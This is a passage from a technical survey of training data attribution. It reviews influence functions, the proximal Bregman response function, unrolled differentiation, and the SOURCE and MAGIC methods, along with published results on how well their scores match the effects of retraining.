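| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The formula did worst on the deepest network, and its results depended heavily on the test image. Weight decay helped every network on the digits but not on CIFAR-10, where the correlation for ResNet18 on the highest-loss image was 0.69 without it and 0.42 with it. In the small convolutional network, the correlation also fell considerably when Basu and colleagues used training images at the 30th percentile of the scores instead of the most influential ones.

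On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. The measured effects were themselves doubtful, because training for two more passes on the full dataset changed the loss on one of the test images by 0.68. Removing one photograph would probably change it much less.

### A dispute about the tests

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network. They found that weight decay still improved the rank correlation, but that width and depth had no statistically significant effect on it. They attribute the earlier trend to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

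The replication by Epifano and colleagues is less damaging than it sounds, because they retrained only the network's top layer after each deletion and calculated the scores from that layer's weights alone. With the lower layers supplying fixed features, the model is close to logistic regression, and its loss is convex however deep the network is. The experiment is therefore unlikely to detect problems caused by non-convexity. They also found that accuracy fell sharply in larger networks on the digits and CIFAR-10.

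Two of their criticisms of the testing method are stronger. First, they show two plots, each with a rank correlation of about 0.85. In one, the predictions follow the true effects closely apart from their scale, and in the other they deviate widely, so similar correlations can hide a large difference in quality. Second, they tracked the test loss while they continued training without one example. The loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply in a network trained on the digits, which suggests that the weights had left the minimum where they started. Basu and colleagues had checked that continuing from the trained weights gave similar results to retraining from scratch, but nobody had shown this for large networks.

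Epifano and colleagues conclude that, because the tests are flawed, there is no evidence that the scores are inaccurate. But flawed tests also provide little evidence that the scores are accurate. Settling the question required separating the formula's errors from the differences between kinds of retraining.

### Five sources of disagreement

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) moves from full retraining to the attribution score in five steps, each changing one thing. The difference each step makes is one part of the total discrepancy between the two.

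| Change | Name of the difference |
| --- | --- |
| Start from the trained weights instead of the original starting weights | Warm-start gap |
| Penalise the distance from the trained weights | Proximity gap |
| Replace the training loss with one that the trained weights already minimise | Non-convergence gap |
| Approximate the network by a linear function and its loss by a quadratic | Linearisation error |
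| Solve the resulting equations approximately | Solver error |

Bae and colleagues call the first three "gaps" because each is a difference between correct answers to different questions. Only the last two are errors in answering a given question.

In minimum-norm regression, the influence formula gives zero, which is correct for continued training but wrong for retraining from scratch, so its error comes entirely from the warm-start gap. There is no gap when the loss is strongly convex, because both procedures reach the same minimum.

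The ImageNet experiment illustrates the non-convergence gap. If training stopped early, continuing it without example i changes the network mostly because the network trains for longer. Bae and colleagues think attribution should exclude the effect of this extra training, and in this respect they consider the formula more useful than retraining.

### The proximal Bregman response function

After the first three changes, the procedure has an exact definition. Let θ̂ be the trained weights, whether or not training converged, and let f_j(θ) be the network's output on example j. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives, for each ε, the weights θ that minimise

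(1/n) Σ D_j(f_j(θ), f_j(θ̂)) − ε ℓ_i(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖².

The first term keeps the network's predictions on the training data close to what they were. D_j is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at a new output lies above its tangent at the old output. If L_j is the loss on example j as a function of the output,

D_j(y, ŷ) = L_j(y) − L_j(ŷ) − L_j′(ŷ)(y − ŷ).

For squared error, with L_j(y) = ½(y − y_j)², this simplifies to ½(y − ŷ)². This expression doesn't contain the true label y_j, so the network is now fitting its own earlier predictions. For classification with the usual loss, D_j likewise compares the old and new predicted probabilities.

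The second term favours parameters that give a higher loss on example i. Setting ε = 1/n cancels that example's weight in the mean loss, which corresponds to deleting the example. The third term keeps the parameters close to θ̂, and λ is the damping constant.

When ε is zero, the first and third terms can't be negative, and both are zero at θ̂. The trained weights are therefore the only minimum, even if training stopped early or many other weights give the same predictions. This requires L_j to be convex in the output, as the usual losses are, but not in the weights. If the network is smooth, the implicit function theorem applies again. The curvature at θ̂ is G + λI, where

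G = (1/n) Σ J_jᵀ L_j″ J_j

and J_j is the derivative of the output f_j with respect to the weights. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix. It omits the part of the Hessian that comes from the bending of the network's own output, so it has no negative eigenvalues. Differentiating with respect to ε gives (G + λI)⁻¹g_i, and the predicted effect on a target m is

(1/n) ∇m(θ̂)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ g_i.

This is the attribution score researchers usually compute for neural networks. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the damped formula is an exact influence for the PBRF, not an approximation. The formula does give the exact derivative, but using it to predict the change at ε = 1/n still leaves a linearisation error. In linear regression, this error arises because the formula omits the leverage factor, so the actual change in the PBRF's weights is the formula's prediction divided by 1 − h_i.

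### How closely the scores match

Bae and colleagues measured the five differences in several models by deleting 20 random examples, one at a time, from each model's training data. In logistic regression with a penalty, all five were small. In the neural networks, the first three were the largest, and the other two, the linearisation and solver errors, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. This held for networks that classify images, reconstruct them or predict numerical values. In a small language model with two layers, trained for only ten passes through the data to avoid overfitting, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

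They also compared the predicted changes in test loss with three kinds of actual change on the handwritten digits. Each table cell gives the Pearson correlation and then the rank correlation. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain network with two hidden layers.

| Actual change measured by | MLP | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining from the start | −0.55 / 0.01 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.06 |
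| Continuing from θ̂ | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| PBRF | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, two unrelated quantities can easily show a correlation of 0.3 by chance, so most of the figures for actual retraining are indistinguishable from zero. The agreement with the PBRF is far too strong to be chance, but for LeNet the rank correlation of 0.52 is much lower than the Pearson correlation, perhaps because a few large effects determine the Pearson figure.

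This test was harder than Koh and Liang's because a random example usually has a tiny effect, which chance differences between training runs can hide. The poor correlations with retraining therefore don't show that the formula would miss an example with a large effect.

Bae and colleagues then varied one network at a time. Widening it reduced the linearisation error, as the kernel approximation predicts. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they saw no strong relationship with depth. Weight decay reduced all five differences. Deleting more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap.

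### What the new definition gives up

The score now describes a small adjustment to the trained network that raises its loss on example i while leaving its other predictions almost unchanged, rather than the network that training without that example would have produced.

The PBRF can differ completely from retraining without an example. In the network u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂, one example determined which feature the network learned to use. The trained network fits both examples exactly, so g_i is zero and the PBRF does not change the weights. The formula therefore matches the PBRF exactly, but neither captures any of the effect of removing that example and retraining.

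Bae and colleagues reply that many uses of attribution don't need the removal effect. They found that the PBRF can also identify influential or mislabelled examples. Their reply seems reasonable for mislabelled data, since a wrong label usually conflicts with what the network has learned from the other examples, and a local adjustment can reveal the conflict. It is less convincing for deciding how much a dataset contributed to a model, or whether a model's output depended on a copyrighted work, because both depend on what would have happened without the data.

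The high correlations are also less impressive because the PBRF's objective was chosen so that its derivative would equal the damped formula. The agreement therefore tests only the size of the linearisation and solver errors. The PBRF gives people developing better algorithms a well-defined quantity to aim for, but the correlations can't show that it is the quantity a user wanted.

The PBRF does not bring attribution closer to efficiency theory either, because it depends on the weights that one training run happened to reach and so is not a population target. Researchers have nevertheless widely adopted this interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it for networks that have not converged, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions.

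### Damping as part of the question

Under this interpretation, damping is more than a device for making a matrix invertible. It determines how far the adjusted network may move from the trained one. In a direction where the loss has curvature κ, the damped formula predicts

κ/(κ + λ)

of the movement that the undamped formula predicts. With λ = 0.001, the value in most of the experiments by Bae and colleagues, this share is 99 per cent for a curvature of 0.1 and 9 per cent for a curvature of 0.0001. More damping makes the linear approximation more accurate and the equations easier to solve, but it widens the proximity gap. A researcher can therefore improve the match with the PBRF by choosing a larger λ, while moving both further from ordinary retraining.

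Stopping after a limited number of training steps has a similar effect to damping, as Bae and colleagues note. Gradient descent moves quickly in directions of high curvature and slowly in flat ones. As a rough rule, t steps with learning rate η resemble a damping constant of 1/(ηt), so 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 correspond to a constant of 0.01. A damped score therefore approximates the effect of continuing training for a limited time without the example.

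### How retrained networks diverge

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, reached a similar conclusion by examining five assumptions.

1. *The loss is convex.* They prove that this is unnecessary. If the Hessian is invertible at a point where the gradient is zero, then slightly changing one example's weight produces another such point nearby, and the formula correctly gives its direction. Nothing guarantees that retraining will end there.
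2. *The Hessian is safely invertible.* In their image classifier the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while typical regularisation was about 0.0001, far too little to correct it. They suggest using only the directions with the largest curvature in absolute value.
3. *The path of training doesn't matter.* One can drop this assumption by differentiating through every training step.
4. *The effects of separate steps add up.* TracIn, a method that sums products of gradients over saved copies of the network, assumes this. The sum omits the way in which an early change alters all the later steps.
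5. *A small change in an example's weight causes a proportionally small change in the final weights.* They found no general remedy for the failure of this assumption.

The last failure occurs because training through regions of negative curvature can amplify small disturbances, which shrink in convex training. If two training runs differ slightly along a direction with curvature h, each further step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01 and h = 5, the difference shrinks to 0.6 per cent of its original size after 100 steps. With h = −5, it grows 130-fold.

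Schioppa and colleagues proved an upper bound on the distance between the two runs that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. Such bounds are often very pessimistic, so they also measured the distance in BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, and in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They gave 16 training examples extra weight and kept everything else the same, including the order of the data. The distance did grow exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

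They then slightly reduced the weight of one example at a time and continued training, using 32 training and 16 test examples in each of nine repetitions. For BERT, the scores predicted the changes in test loss well after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was lower from the start and declined steadily. Training was deterministic, so chance can't explain this decline.

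Schioppa and colleagues conclude that the formula should not be judged by retraining from scratch, because it can predict only a limited amount of fine-tuning. Within that limit, they used it to correct mistaken predictions. For each mistake, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, relabelled them with the test example's correct label, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this clearly outperformed relabelling random examples whose label matched the mistaken prediction. For the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2 per cent.

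### Further training as the reference

In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) turn this limited claim into a definition. They consider someone who has downloaded a trained model but has no access to its training procedure. That person can't find out what an example contributed to the model, but can measure how sensitive the model is to it.

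Their reference quantity compares two continuations of training from θ̂, one on the data without example i and one on all the data:

average of [m(weights after training without i) − m(weights after training on everything)].

The average is over random orders of the data. Subtracting the second continuation removes the effect of longer training, which would otherwise obscure the effect of the example. Unlike the PBRF, this definition uses the ordinary training loss, so comparing it with the formula is a more independent test. It is still a local quantity and cannot be used to determine what retraining from scratch would have produced.

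Wei and colleagues also derive a more general influence formula for weights that have not converged. It replaces g_i with g_i + H_iδ, where H_i is the Hessian of example i's loss and δ is the change in the weights that further training on all the data would cause. The extra term estimates how that training would change the gradient on example i. Most methods omit this term, and Wei and colleagues omit it in their experiments.

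Those experiments used four tabular datasets, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and BERT on sentence sentiment, with up to 100 deleted examples per dataset and 100 random orders for each deletion. They measured agreement between predicted and actual effects by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two are proportional.

A plain inner product of gradients, with no Hessian, was most accurate after a small amount of further training, then became less accurate. This makes sense because the first few steps hardly depend on curvature. Influence formulas with an iteratively computed inverse Hessian kept their accuracy as training continued, and sometimes improved, but never matched the plain inner product's peak. All methods did much worse on images and text than on tabular data.

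The stable results that Wei and colleagues found don't clearly contradict the fading that Schioppa and colleagues observed, since agreement was low for the image and text models. Unlike Schioppa and colleagues, Wei and colleagues also averaged over many runs, which may cancel much of the divergence between individual runs. Averaging improved the agreement in every case, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 runs.

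### Errors in inverting the Hessian

Some of the failures described above could come from poor computation. On Iris, however, Basu and colleagues found that approximating the inverse Hessian lowered the correlation only slightly compared with computing it exactly, though the drop was larger in deeper networks. Without weight decay, even the exact inverse gave a correlation of just 0.51, so that failure comes from the formula.

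Larger networks are a different matter. The usual iterative method, which Koh and Liang introduced to deep learning, approaches (G + λI)⁻¹v for a gradient v by repeating

u ← u − α(G + λI)u + αv,

where α is a step size and G is estimated from a random batch of data each time. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping after J steps adds roughly 1/(αJ) to the damping constant. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, this adds 0.01. Someone who intended a damping of 0.001 would actually be using 0.011, and the share of movement in a direction with curvature 0.0001 would fall from 9 per cent to below 1 per cent.

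To reduce this error, Wang and colleagues use EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation of the Hessian, to rescale every step so that flat directions converge faster. Their method, ASTRA, usually converges in fewer than 200 steps. They compared it with EK-FAC alone at the same damping, so only the accuracy of the inverse differed. To measure the LDS, they retrained networks on 100 random halves of each dataset and averaged over random seeds.

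For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, averaging the scores of several networks gave an LDS of 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA. Most of the formula's apparent failure with EK-FAC was therefore due to numerical error. EK-FAC makes extra simplifying assumptions about convolutional layers, which helps explain the large improvement for the ResNet. In many of the other settings, a single network reached an LDS of about 0.5 with ASTRA.

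When Wang and colleagues kept only the part of the solution in high-curvature directions, the LDS fell substantially on two image datasets. This counts against the suggestion by Schioppa and colleagues to discard low-curvature directions. The importance of these directions may also explain why Bae and colleagues found so little solver error. They measured it by changes in the outputs on the training data, and moving in a low-curvature direction hardly changes those outputs, although it can change the prediction on a new input.

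These results also complicate the view that the formula describes only a nearby adjustment, because the scores predicted a good part of the differences between networks retrained from scratch. The test deletes half of the data and averages over training runs, so it measures larger and steadier effects than the single deletions Bae and colleagues studied. It also does not detect errors of scale.

Better computation has limits, however. On one dataset of clothing images, a more accurate inverse helped much more once Wang and colleagues averaged over several networks. They suggest that the main obstacle there was the failure of an assumption, such as the unique minimum, which solving the equations more accurately cannot fix. Even an LDS of 0.6 leaves well over half of the variation in rank unexplained.

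## Random and unfinished training runs

The attribution formula applies to weights at a minimum of the loss, which many training runs never reach. Researchers can instead treat training as a finite sequence of random steps and study how the result depends on each example. This approach does not require training to converge or the loss to have a unique minimum.

### Differentiating the training steps

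At step t, stochastic gradient descent draws a batch of B examples and updates the weights by

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − (η_t/B) Σ ∇ℓ_j(θ_t),

where the sum runs over the batch and η_t is the learning rate. Now multiply the loss on example i by 1 − ε throughout training, so that ε = 1 deletes it. The final weights are then a function of ε, and unrolled differentiation finds its derivative by applying the chain rule to every step. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write the calculation as a recursion. Let the response r_t be the derivative of θ_t with respect to ε, taken at ε = 0. It starts at zero and follows

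r_(t+1) = (I − η_t H_t) r_t + (η_t/B) ∇ℓ_i(θ_t).

H_t is the Hessian of the mean loss over the batch. The last term is example i's contribution to the weight update at this step, and it appears only when the batch contains that example. The factor I − η_t H_t carries forward contributions from earlier steps, shrinking them where the loss curves upwards, preserving them in flat directions and amplifying them where the loss curves downwards. After T steps, the predicted effect of removal on a target m is ∇m(θ_T)ᵀ r_T.

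Suppose every batch contains all n examples, the learning rate is constant, and the gradient on example i stays at g in a direction with curvature κ. After T steps the response in that direction is

(1 − (1 − ηκ)^T) · g/(nκ).

For large T this is the ordinary influence formula. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the response has reached almost all of its limit in a direction with curvature 0.1, but only 1 per cent of it in a direction with curvature 0.0001. In the lower-curvature direction, the undamped formula overstates the example's effect a hundredfold.

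However, unrolling doesn't solve the problem of exact fitting. Suppose a model has one weight, θ, which starts at 0, and one training example, whose loss is ½(1 − θ)². With very small steps, the final weight is 1 − e^(−wt), where w is the multiplier on the example's loss and t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Without the example, the weight stays at 0.

| Training time t | Fitted weight | Predicted removal effect | Actual removal effect |
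| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.63 | −0.37 | −0.63 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.15 | −0.95 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −0.0005 | −1.00 |

With enough training, the model fits the example almost as well at half weight as at full weight, so the derivative approaches zero while the effect of removing the example approaches its maximum. Unrolling is therefore most useful for runs that stop well before an exact fit.

### Attribution for a distribution of models

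The response is specific to one run, with one random start and one sequence of batches. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose distributional attribution, which predicts how the distribution of trained models depends on the dataset. Because training involves random choices, the target m is random even for a fixed dataset. The distributional influence of an example is the difference between the distributions of m with and without that example. This difference can be the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

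To estimate these quantities without retraining, they train several networks on the full data, predict how removing the example would change each network's output, and shift the output by that amount. The shifted outputs approximate a sample from the distribution of outputs of networks trained without the example.

Which training data appear most influential depends on how the change in predictions is measured. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but changed the distribution more, because the predictions of different runs spread much further apart. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also ranked random subsets of two larger datasets by the measured effects of removing them. The top tenth by change in mean and the top tenth by change in variance shared only 8 to 11 per cent of their members,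 about what chance would produce.

This view also explains why attribution methods so often do badly in tests that delete one example at a time. Suppose the average effects of deleting different examples have a standard deviation one tenth as large as the standard deviation between runs. Even a method that predicted every average effect exactly would have a correlation of only 0.10 with the results of one retraining per deletion. Averaging over 100 retrainings per deletion would raise the correlation to 0.71, and averaging over 400 would raise it to 0.89.

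Mlodozeniec and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained on UCI Concrete, a standard dataset for predicting the strength of concrete. The correlation for single deletions was close to zero with one run each and approached 90 per cent with hundreds. They chose the random seeds for the original and retrained networks independently, so the result didn't depend on matching the runs. This suggests that some of the near-zero correlations in earlier tests, such as those with 20 random deletions, came from too few retrainings rather than a bad formula.

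### Convergence to the influence formula

Late in training, the recursion can settle down. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that when the weights approach local minima, the response approaches

(1/n) H⁺ g_i + a component in the flat directions of H.

H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H. The loss need not be convex, and it can have many minima. The theorem assumes that:

1. the Hessian of the mean loss and the gradient of example i are bounded and change gradually with the weights;
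2. the learning rates shrink, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite;
3. the weights and the response stay bounded;
4. at every local minimum, the gradient of example i has no component in the flat directions;
5. at the local minima, every curvature is either exactly zero or above some fixed positive value;
6. near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges uniformly, and fast enough that the remaining distance, added up over time, is finite.

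The fourth assumption keeps the response from growing without limit. If the example pushes the weights along a flat direction, nothing pulls them back, so the response increases with every pass through the data.

Even when all six assumptions hold, the component in the flat directions may never converge, and it generally depends on the history of the run. It has no effect on a target whose gradient is zero in those directions. In generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, this component is zero throughout training. If the weights approach a saddle point instead of a minimum, Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the response to diverge, because an arbitrarily small change in the loss can then change where training ends up.

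### Which overparameterised networks qualify

Several of these assumptions exclude common networks and training setups. ReLU units violate the first because their corners can make the Hessian jump. The second rules out a constant learning rate, and every real run is finite in any case. The third fails for a classifier that separates its training labels perfectly and has no weight penalty, because its loss keeps falling as the weights grow.

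The gradient condition is easier to meet than it looks, because it holds automatically in directions that leave the network's function unchanged. It fails if the parameters can change in a way that keeps the total training loss constant but improves the fit to one example at the expense of another.

The fourth assumption also holds at any minimum where the network fits every label exactly under squared error, but only because g_i is zero there. The theorem then gives a response of zero in every curved direction, as it does in minimum-norm regression. So an overparameterised network can satisfy the assumption and still receive attribution scores that carry no information about the effect of deleting a training example.

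The condition on curvature is harder to judge. The two-weight network meets it when the regression slope isn't zero and violates it where its two lines of minima cross. For a larger network, the curvature may have a positive lower bound that is too small to be useful. With a learning rate of 0.03, the response in a direction with curvature 0.0001 takes about 330,000 steps to get 63 per cent of the way to its limit. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained their network on handwritten digits for 1,560 steps.

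The best candidate is therefore a network with smooth units, a weight penalty strong enough to prevent an exact fit, and a long training run with a falling learning rate. Even then, the theorem only shows that one derivative approaches another, and does not bound the difference between that derivative and the effect of a full deletion.

### Low-temperature distributions

A second theorem assumes a distribution for the final weights instead of modelling the training steps. The distribution is Boltzmann, with density proportional to exp(−βL(θ)), where L is the mean loss. A large β (low temperature) concentrates the probability near the global minima. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider every smooth rule that moves each possible θ by a small amount, and ask which one best turns this distribution into the one obtained when example i has slightly less weight. As β tends to infinity, no rule does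 better to leading order than the pseudoinverse influence formula. The proof again assumes that non-zero curvatures are bounded away from zero, and also that the loss on example i is the same at all global minima.

The theorem's measure of success is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, divided by β. In the limit, this becomes the average amount by which the new loss at the moved weights exceeds its minimum, so it doesn't depend on how probability is divided among different minima. If deleting an example made training twice as likely to end at one minimum as at another, a rule that missed the change would score no worse on this measure.

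### Tests on concrete and digits

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the first theorem on UCI Concrete by comparing the changes predicted by unrolling with those predicted by the influence formula. The correlation rose during training to about 90 per cent, and it was higher for smaller learning rates, as the theorem suggests. The gradient of the target had only a tiny component in the flat directions, so omitting them had little effect. The networks had thousands of weights for about 1,000 examples, which makes the result relevant to overparameterised models. But the test only compared two predictions with each other, and both could be wrong about retraining.

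A separate test did involve retraining networks, without a chosen part of the Concrete data. Their outputs were closer to the shifted outputs than to the original ones, in both mean and Wasserstein distance. On the handwritten digits, the influence formula identified training images whose removal would reduce the variance of a target without changing its mean much.

That success does not extend to ranking in general. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues scored each method on random subsets, the influence formula predicted changes in the mean reasonably well, with or without an approximate Hessian, but only full unrolling predicted changes in variance well. They also found that EK-FAC could get the scale of the changes badly wrong. The usual LDS misses such errors, so they recommend a version based on the Wasserstein distance.

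### SOURCE

Unrolling a long run exactly means computing with the curvature at every step, and standard implementations also store every intermediate set of weights. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduced a cheaper approximation called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. It also ignores correlations between steps. In a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps at learning rate η then multiplies the example's average gradient by

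(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ,

where the ordinary formula would multiply it by 1/σ. The following table compares the two for K = 100 and η = 0.1, along with a damped formula that uses the constant 1/(ηK) = 0.1.

| Curvature σ | Ordinary formula | Damped formula | SOURCE, one segment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 0 | undefined | 10 | 10 |

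The damped formula approximates single-segment SOURCE well, which supports the rough rule linking the damping constant to the length of training.

Later segments also erase part of the changes made by earlier ones. A segment of the same length keeps e^(−10σ) of any earlier change, which is less than 0.01 per cent where the curvature σ is 1 but 90 per cent where it is 0.01. Because SOURCE accounts for this, it can attribute a model's behaviour to the first stage of its training after a second stage on different data. The ordinary formula cannot represent the order of the stages.

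Bae and colleagues used six saved copies of each network, which took about six times as much computation as the influence formula. They compared methods by retraining networks of up to 120 million weights on 100 random subsets of the training data. When each method used a single training run, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task. When scores were averaged over ten runs, it had the highest LDS on every task except a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

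The more informative tests used networks whose training was unfinished. In networks trained for only three passes on partly corrupted data, the influence formula did worse than TracIn, which uses no curvature, although it had beaten TracIn in the earlier tests. SOURCE did best both there and on networks trained in two stages, where its scores from a single run usually beat the other methods' averaged scores. When a single training example was deleted, however, every method's correlations dropped sharply, as expected from the argument about noise.

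SOURCE gains stability by using the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature. It therefore omits the amplification of small changes that the exact recursion includes. This may be a sensible trade-off when the aim is to predict an average over runs.

### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, took the opposite approach and removed the randomness. They point out that the squared error of any attribution method comes from the gap between the prediction and the average outcome of training, and from the variance of that outcome between runs, which no method can reduce. Fixing the random start and the order of the data makes this variance zero. The task is then to predict what this particular run would have produced if certain examples had carried no weight.

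MAGIC computes the exact derivative for such a run. The recursion for the response needs a separate vector for every training example, so MAGIC works backwards instead. For plain gradient descent it starts with v_T = ∇m(θ_T) and repeats

v_t = (I − η_t H_t) v_(t+1).

At each step, the method adds (η_t/B) ∇ℓ_i(θ_t)ᵀ v_(t+1) to the score of every example i in the batch. One backward pass scores the whole training set for one target. The method stores only a few intermediate states and recomputes the others. Scoring the training set for one CIFAR-10 test image takes three to five times as long as training the network, about 15 minutes on one processor, and each further test image takes as long again.

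Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random subsets of 1 per cent of the training data and retrained with everything else unchanged. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it had an LDS of 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, but they became less accurate as the deleted share rose towards 20 per cent, because the derivative describes only small changes to the weighting of the training data.

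These are by far the best results for deep networks in this field, and they show that the first-order idea can work without convexity or convergence. Some of the shortfall of TRAK and EK-FAC may arise because they estimate average effects over possible runs, while the test measured effects in a single run.

### Smooth training recipes

MAGIC replaces the old conditions with the requirement that the result of training be a smooth function of the examples' weights, so that the derivative changes little when the weights do. The trimmed mean meets this requirement, but the median doesn't. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training routines also fail it, and that finding a smooth variant can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores don't measure the effect of the data used in those steps.

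Even a smooth run becomes harder to predict as it gets longer or takes larger steps. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed one example from a single training step and measured the effect at the end of the run. They trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which rescales each weight's gradient by a running average of its past size. Most unrolling methods assume plain gradient descent, so Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried for each model.

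| Model | AdamW formula, high rate | AdamW formula, low rate | Plain formula, high rate | Plain formula, low rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network, digits | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Using the right optimiser helped in every case, as did lowering the learning rate. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the first-order approximation at each step, whose error grows with the learning rate and accumulates over later steps. The faster formula they built on also approximates the Hessian by products of gradients, which may account for some of the error.

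In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to language models they trained from scratch on equal parts of web text and synthetic arithmetic. In a model with 86 million parameters, the backward vector grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. At 0.5 per cent, it takes about 18,000 steps to exceed the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold, and the run had 30,518 steps. Almost 45 per cent of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the vector's length kept the scores finite but did not make them accurate. The LDS was 0.22 for one random seed and 0.17 for another, and with only 12 retrained subsets each, neither was distinguishable from zero.

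Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from four saved copies of a model with 152 million parameters, trained each for another 100 steps, and attributed only those steps. The median LDS was 0.99 in three of the stretches and 0.86 in the other, which began just as the model was starting to solve the test problems. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks of text per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400.

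The optimiser constant ε_root also made a decisive difference. AdamW divides by √v, where v is the running average of a weight's squared gradient. The derivative of √v grows without bound as v approaches zero, so MAGIC needs to divide by √(v + ε_root) instead. The results for the 86-million-parameter model were as follows.

| ε_root | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Scores not finite, even over a short stretch |
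| 10⁻⁶ | LDS of 0.96 over a short stretch |
| 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻² | Full training solved none of 200 test problems, against 189 with the usual recipe |

The constant probably prevents learning by shrinking the steps. For a weight whose gradients are typically about 0.0001, an ε_root of 10⁻⁴ cuts the step to 1 per cent of its normal size. With the same architecture and kind of data, the score can be undefined, accurate or irrelevant, depending on a setting that most users never look at. In their tests, Lee and colleagues found no value of ε_root that gave both a capable model and stable scores for the full run.

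### One run or all possible runs

The choice between fixed-run and distributional attribution depends on the counterfactual question. Someone who wants to know why a particular deployed model gave an answer needs fixed-run attribution, while someone deciding which data to buy for the next model needs distributional attribution, because the next run will have a different random seed.

An accurate score for one training run can be weak evidence about what the same text would do in another. Lee and colleagues scored identical blocks of text in four short runs that differed only in batch size, optimiser or ε_root. The rank correlations between the runs' scores were between −0.01 and 0.09, and correlations between random seeds were similarly low. If two runs' scores correlate at 0.05, roughly 5 per cent of the variation comes from something the runs share. One would then need to average the scores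 from about 80 runs to reach a correlation of 0.9 with that shared part.

Broader patterns were more stable. Across runs, worked arithmetic examples appeared more than twice as often as expected among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. The 152-million-parameter model solved none of the 200 test problems when all of these examples were deleted from a later stage of training, compared with 148 when the same number of random blocks were deleted.

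Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging perfect fixed-run predictions over many seeds gives perfect predictions of the average effect, whereas the average can't be turned back into predictions for each run. This is correct for predictions of actual deletions, but less straightforward for derivatives. Suppose each run ends in one of two valleys, where the network's output is 0 or 1, and deleting an example raises the share of runs that end at 1 from 50 to 60 per cent. The average effect is then 0.1. In nearly every run, though, a tiny change in the example's weight leaves the network in the same valley, so the derivative is close to zero. Only the few runs near the boundary between the valleys have large derivatives, and a modest sample of runs will usually miss them.

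Fixed-run attribution also depends on a convention for deleting an example. MAGIC gives the deleted example zero weight and leaves its place in the batch empty. If the next example moved up to fill the gap, every later batch would change, and the effect could be as large as that of a new seed. Distributional attribution avoids this choice because it compares two distributions without pairing their runs. However, it still concerns one dataset, so averaging over initialisations and batches doesn't remove the randomness in which examples were sampled, which is the randomness that efficiency theory addresses.

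## Language models

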